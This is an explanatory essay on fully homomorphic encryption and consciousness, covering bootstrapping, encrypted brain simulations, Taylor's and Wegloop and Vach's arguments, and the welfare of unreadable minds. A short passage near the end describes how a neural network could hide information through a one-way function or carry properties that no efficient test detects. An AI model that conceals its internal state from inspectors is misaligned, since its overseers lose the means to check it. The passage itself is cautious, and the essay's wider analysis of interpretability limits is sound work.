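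Noise also limits how much the computer can calculate. Adding encrypted bits adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. The noisy part of 714 is 7, so multiplying three copies of 714 gives a noisy part of 7³ = 343, which is bigger than the key, 101. Dividing by the key leaves a remainder of 40, which is even, so 1 AND 1 AND 1 wrongly comes out as 0.

In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way around this limit, called bootstrapping. The owner gives the computer an encrypted copy of the key. Before a number gets too noisy, the computer runs the decryption procedure on it under encryption. The result is a new encryption of the same bit, with only the noise that the procedure added. According to the slides *Fully Homomorphic*, a scheme that can run its own decryption circuit under encryption can be turned into one that runs any circuit.

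Nobody has proved that any of these schemes is secure. Many modern ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and researchers generally believe that these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The schemes can also require large keys and long running times. One early implementation of the integer scheme had a public key of 802 megabytes, which a later version cut to 10.1 megabytes. Newer schemes are much faster, but on ordinary processors an encrypted calculation still commonly takes thousands of times as long as a plain one, and sometimes far longer. At 10,000 times as long, a brain simulation that normally runs in real time would need almost three hours to simulate one second of thought.

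### What an onlooker can still see

Homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program. Whoever runs the computer in the toy example can't tell what 714 stands for, but can see that the machine added two numbers and then multiplied them. If the program simulates a brain and its owner encrypts only the brain's state, an onlooker could read the equations for the neurons and recognise a brain simulation, but couldn't tell whether the simulated person was asleep, in pain or doing arithmetic.

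The owner can also hide the program by encrypting a description of it and giving that to a universal program, which can run any program from its description. An onlooker then sees only the universal program and a limit on the hidden program's running time and memory. The computer has to run for a fixed number of steps, because nobody without the key can tell when the hidden program has finished. A brain simulation and a weather forecast would look the same to the onlooker if the owner gave them the same limits.

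### A key in another galaxy

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a computer would produce your consciousness if it ran a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain and the only key were hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker.

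Aaronson explored one possible answer, without claiming that it was correct, in which a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large, lasting records. A brain may do this. An ordinary computer has a clean layer of 0s and 1s that we can copy and predict without knowing the microscopic details, so on this view a normal digital simulation wouldn't be conscious, whether or not it was encrypted. A simulation that did depend on microscopic fluctuations couldn't be completely encrypted, because the fluctuations themselves would be unencrypted.

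### Taylor's argument

In October 2025 Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), used the thought experiment to argue about how much physics can tell us. By mental states she mainly means beliefs, such as the belief that there is a wall behind you. She assumes that mental states supervene on physical ones, so there is a function h that gives the mental state for each physical state. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

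1. A digital computer can be conscious, for example when it simulates a brain.
2. Homomorphic encryption can be secure against any computer that the laws of physics allow.
3. If someone encrypts the simulation and keeps the key beside the computer, the simulation is still conscious.
4. Moving the key far away makes no difference.
5. Destroying the key makes no difference either.
6. The encrypted mind therefore has beliefs that nobody can work out from the physical state of the universe in polynomial time, so h exists but is not tractable.

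Many people would reject the claim that digital computers can be conscious. Taylor defends it partly with an argument from Chalmers. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a person's brain with electronic parts that do the same jobs. The person behaves exactly as before, and still describes colours as vivid. If electronics can't support experience, the person's experience must fade or suddenly vanish without any change in what they say or do. Either outcome is hard to believe, but someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept it.

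Much of the argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Adele Lopez, replying to Taylor, suggested considering a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions about them. Few people would deny that the robot's program can contain a map of a room, or that the map is still there after someone encrypts the program. If the encryption is secure, an observer without the key can't recover the map, even though the physical facts determine its content.

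The assumption about encryption is plausible but unproven. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't establish it, because encryption needs problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst case.

Taylor argues that encryption with a nearby key wouldn't remove consciousness. She imagines a company that uses simulated brains as workers, encrypting them while they work and decrypting the results, in the hope that the work gets done without anyone experiencing it. The workers might write papers about consciousness, and it would be strange if the company got those papers without any of the experience that normally goes with writing them. The toy scheme supports her, because decrypting each bit takes only a division and a check. That is far too little computation to write a paper, so the computer must have written it under encryption.

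She then imagines moving the key one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. If this ended the simulation's consciousness, it would either stop at a particular centimetre or fade along the way. Arguments from many small steps can mislead when each step changes something slightly, as when we remove a heap of sand grain by grain and can't say which grain made the difference. But moving the key changes nothing in the computer. The argument works if we accept that a mind depends only on what happens where it is.

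Destroying a distant key doesn't change anything in the computer either. If destroying the key ended the simulation's consciousness, then someone who later guessed the key would bring it back. The forum discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* gives a similar example. A company asks two encrypted simulations with the same design, Alice and Charlie, whether they are conscious. Charlie produces a convincing proof that he is. Bob, who looks after Alice, has ruined her key by getting it wet, so her answer is gibberish. He concludes that Alice is still conscious but can no longer prove it.

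According to the same discussion, the computer in known schemes needs a public key to keep calculating and an encrypted copy of the secret key for bootstrapping. These normally determine the secret key, so the contents still supervene on the computer's physical state after the original key is destroyed. Someone with unlimited time could recover them by trying every possible key until one matched, but that search is intractable.

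Taylor also considers whether a complete history of the universe would help, since it would include the moment when someone created the key. She replies that a mind shouldn't depend directly on the distant past, and that a computer could in principle have started in the same encrypted state by chance. An observer who had the history could still use it to find the key, so her conclusion applies to what an observer can learn from the present state.

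### Reading encrypted emails from the inside

Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a related case from Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key used to encrypt them, but not the secret key needed to decrypt them. She scans her brain, encrypts a simulation of it with the public key, and has a computer simulate her reading the emails. If the simulation is conscious, it experiences reading them in plain English, although decrypting them from outside would take exponential time.

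The simulated Alice can't tell anyone outside what the emails say, because her messages would be encrypted too. Running the whole computation backwards could bring her out of the encryption, but it would make her forget what she had read. Aaronson suspects most people would see this as a puzzle about the mind, and about which physical systems count as Alice, rather than as a new way for physics to solve hard problems.

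In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption. In the theory Kosoy sketched, a program is running only if, given what Alice knows about physics and mathematics, different outputs from the program would have meant a different physical history. Without the key, Alice can't work out how her possible thoughts would affect the numbers in the computer, so she shouldn't expect to experience anything there. This would block Taylor's conclusion, but it makes Alice's experience depend on whether she knows the key.

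### Finding a translation and using one

Taylor's argument seems to conflict with the reply that a rock doesn't play chess because translating its states into moves would take as much work as playing. Without the key, translating the encrypted numbers into thoughts could take far more work than simulating the brain from scratch. By the standard in that reply, the computer would stop simulating a brain when someone destroyed the key.

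We can avoid this result by distinguishing how hard a translation is to find from how hard it is to use. In the toy scheme, the translation is to divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. This is quick whether or not anyone knows the number is 101. The rock probably has no quick translation, but an encrypted chess program would still have one after its owner lost the key, so it would still be playing chess.

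The key also has to be short. If it could be as long as the message, a suitable key would turn any message into any other of the same length. Any string of bits in a computer would then encode every possible mind of that size. A key of a few thousand bits can't do this, because it is far too short to contain a person's thoughts.

Lopez similarly suggested taking into account the length of the description that the translation needs. One participant in the *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* discussion went further and proposed that an encrypted mind is conscious, but its weight falls exponentially with the length of its key. If each extra bit halved the weight, a mind with a 1,000-bit key would count for about 10⁻³⁰¹ as much as the same mind without encryption. This seems too severe, since a longer key wouldn't change any of the mind's thoughts.

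Counting the encrypted program as a real computation doesn't make h tractable. Each encrypted mind can be translated quickly with its own key, but h has to work for every physical state, so computing h would require finding the right key each time.

### Whether the mind goes beyond physics

Taylor draws a further conclusion about what exists. She allows that reality may include more than physics, for example if our universe is a simulation running on a computer outside it. She then asks whether mental states can be efficiently computed from all the facts about reality, and considers three options:

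| Her name for the option | What it means |
|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | Even all the facts about reality, and all its computing power, aren't enough to work out the encrypted mind's beliefs efficiently. |
| Reality exceeds physics, computationally | The beliefs can be worked out efficiently, but only with more computing power than physics allows. |
| Reality exceeds physics, informationally | Reality contains extra information, perhaps including high-level facts about minds, that makes the beliefs easy to work out. |

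Taylor finds it least intuitive that mind exceeds reality, because the experience would seem to require an enormous extra computation that has nowhere to take place. It is easier to imagine that reality has more computing power than physics. We could simulate a simple world whose inhabitants protect their messages with RSA, then read the messages with a quantum computer that they couldn't build. But if reality has so much computing power, it is puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with less. If reality instead contains more information than physics, then even a full microscopic description leaves something out. Taylor favours the view that reality exceeds physics in one of these two ways, and either would make strict physicalism false.

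Other readers had no problem with the option she likes least. J Bostock saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should let anyone compute its contents efficiently. Another objection rests on an analogy between the encrypted mind and a rainbow. The state of the air, the light and the observer determines how the rainbow looks. Calculating its appearance from every particle might be too hard even for a quantum computer, but we wouldn't conclude that its appearance goes beyond physics. On this view, how efficiently observers can work something out has no bearing on what exists.

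Taylor replied that it isn't clear whether the rainbow calculation is hard. Predicting turbulence far ahead may be hard, for example, but working out the current pattern of flow from the positions and speeds of the particles should be manageable. If the rainbow calculation is hard, she thought it would raise the same puzzle as encryption. Her intuition is that some process produces our experiences, so if that process involves a hard computation, the computation must be happening somewhere.

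But the process that produces the encrypted mind's thoughts happens in the computer, and it is slow rather than intractable. Working out those thoughts from outside is intractable, but the mind doesn't need anyone to do that. RSA-260 likewise had its prime factors before Eric Lu found them, and didn't need a hidden computer to factor it first. The rainbow objection therefore seems right. If Taylor's earlier steps are correct, they show that physics can fix what a mind believes without giving us a practical way to find out, but not that anything exists beyond physics.

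### One encrypted file with two meanings

In 2020 Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, used a simpler encryption scheme to argue that simulating a person's behaviour doesn't reproduce the person's experience. Their scheme has no noise. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by the key, and the remainder is the bit. Some numbers decrypt properly with two different keys:

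| Encrypted number | 15 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit with key 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit with key 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These four numbers cover every combination of two bits, so one encrypted file can contain any two messages of the same length. The same method can handle longer calculations with larger prime keys.

Wegloop and Vach argue that a simulation that behaves like a person need not have the same experience as that person. They imagine a program that simulates how a person responds to a video. Two videos, one of someone asking "What is your name?" and one of a cat playing with yarn, are encrypted as one file, and the program runs on it once, under encryption. Decrypting the output with one key gives the person's response to the question, and decrypting it with another gives the response to the cat. If the simulation had to have the person's experience, this single calculation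 would be both the experience of hearing the question and the very different experience of watching the cat.

The contradiction disappears if the calculation produces two experiences, and it might, because the computer is doing two calculations at once, much as a laptop can run two programs. When it adds or multiplies two whole numbers, it also adds or multiplies their remainders after dividing by 3 and their remainders after dividing by 5.

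Wegloop and Vach consider this reply but think it implies far too many experiences. Given a shaken box of sand, we could choose grains whose positions happen to encode the video and later the person's response. The box would then count as simulating the person too. This objection has the same weakness as Putnam's argument about rocks, because it matches one run and ignores what would have happened with a different video. The list of chosen grains would also be at least as long as the video, unlike a short key.

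The scheme can still produce calculations that nobody intended. Dividing the numbers in the table by 2 gives the bits 1, 0, 0 and 0, a third message that the owner didn't choose. With a whole video, the third message would probably be meaningless static.

Wegloop and Vach acknowledge that their encryption scheme may not be secure, and secure schemes needn't share its ambiguity. If a public-key scheme always decrypts correctly, every secret key that matches the public key must decrypt a properly encrypted file to the same message. They also argue only that similar behaviour is not enough to show that two systems have similar experiences, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. They leave open whether simulations are conscious, and whether copying a brain's physical processes would copy its experiences.

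### Whether brains and trained networks are like this

An unfamiliar code is usually much easier to break than good encryption. Some people say brains are already encrypted because nobody knows how to read them, but researchers decoding brain activity know what a person is hearing or seeing, and can rely on similar stimuli producing similar patterns. Under encryption, the inputs are as unreadable as everything else, and the same state looks different each time. In the toy scheme, 0 might become 509, 814 or 1,216. Averaging repeated recordings, which helps with noisy brain signals, wouldn't help here because the numbers being averaged look random.

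A brain also receives unencrypted inputs, such as light reaching the eye, and sends unencrypted commands to the muscles through ordinary nerve signals. If it encrypted its activity in between, it would need its own mechanisms for encryption and decryption, and a complete recording would include them. They might still be hard to find, since cryptographers have methods for scrambling a program so that it uses a key without revealing it. But there is no evidence that evolution produced anything similar.

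In the discussion of her post, Taylor said that a cell-level scan of a small animal would be difficult to interpret, but that none of the difficulties was clearly a computationally hard problem. This fits the evidence from worms and flies, where much of the difficulty comes from missing information about synapses and neuropeptides. The proofs that circuit search is NP-hard concern the worst case, so they don't contradict her.

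Artificial networks might hide information by learning a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example. A network can in principle carry out any calculation of limited length, so it could multiply two primes and keep only the product in a later layer. The product determines the primes, but an observer who saw only that layer would have no practical way to recover them. Someone with access to the whole network could still read the primes from an earlier layer. Such functions may also be hard to learn through ordinary training, which works by small improvements, because a nearly correct version of a cryptographic function can be no better than a guess.

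Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treated a layer's activations as a code. They report that for some tasks, polynomial-time decoders would almost always fail on the most efficient code. But they also say that nobody knows how hard typical networks are to decode, and that less efficient codes have advantages for real networks.

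One reason is dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the neurons. If ten layers each lost 20% of their neurons, a code with no redundancy would keep about 11% of its information (0.8¹⁰), while a redundant code could carry about 80% of a layer's capacity through all ten. Marshall and Kirchner found that networks trained with more dropout used more redundant codes, but they were unsure whether this makes a whole layer easier to interpret.

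Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that a network can have properties that no efficient test will detect. Somebody could therefore deliberately make part of a network unreadable. That doesn't mean ordinary training does so, and researchers have already read intermediate steps and hidden instructions from the activations of ordinary language models.

### Judging the welfare of a mind nobody can read

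We usually judge how someone is doing from what they say, how they behave, and sometimes what is happening in their brain. An inspector without the key could get none of this evidence from a securely encrypted mind. The encrypted numbers would look the same to the inspector whether the simulated person was happy, suffering or absent. An inspector who thought there was a 10% chance of suffering before looking at the numbers should still think so afterwards.

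The program or the computer's history might provide better evidence. If the owner encrypted only the data, the inspector could still see that the program simulated a brain. Records might also show what the owner ran before encryption. Rules to protect such minds would therefore work best if they applied before encryption, for example by requiring the owner to allow an inspection or leave a copy of the key with someone trustworthy.

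The philosophical arguments don't settle how to treat a simulation that might be suffering. On the view that Aaronson explored, a fully reversible simulation wouldn't be conscious, and he added that it is unclear what killing one would mean if we could restore it from a backup. He also suggested that someone could undo simulated torture by reversing the computation. But if the simulation was conscious, restoring it from a backup wouldn't obviously make up for its earlier suffering, and nobody could check whether the backup was any happier without the decryption key.

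Wegloop and Vach say their argument suggests that simulating a happy person and simulating a suffering person might be ethically equivalent. They warn against relying on this, because people are quick to conclude that actions that benefit them cause no suffering. They think it may sometimes be best to treat a simulation as though it had the experiences it appears to have. However, this approach gives no guidance for an encrypted simulation, which has no apparent experiences.

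It might still be possible to help an encrypted mind. Anyone with the public key can usually add new calculations to an encrypted program, just as Alice added a simulation of herself. If they knew how the simulation stored its state, they could run a second program, under the same encryption, that checked for signs of suffering and changed the simulation when it found them. Nobody outside would learn whether it had found any. But to write the second program, they would need a reliable way to detect suffering in a simulation that isn't encrypted, and nobody has one.
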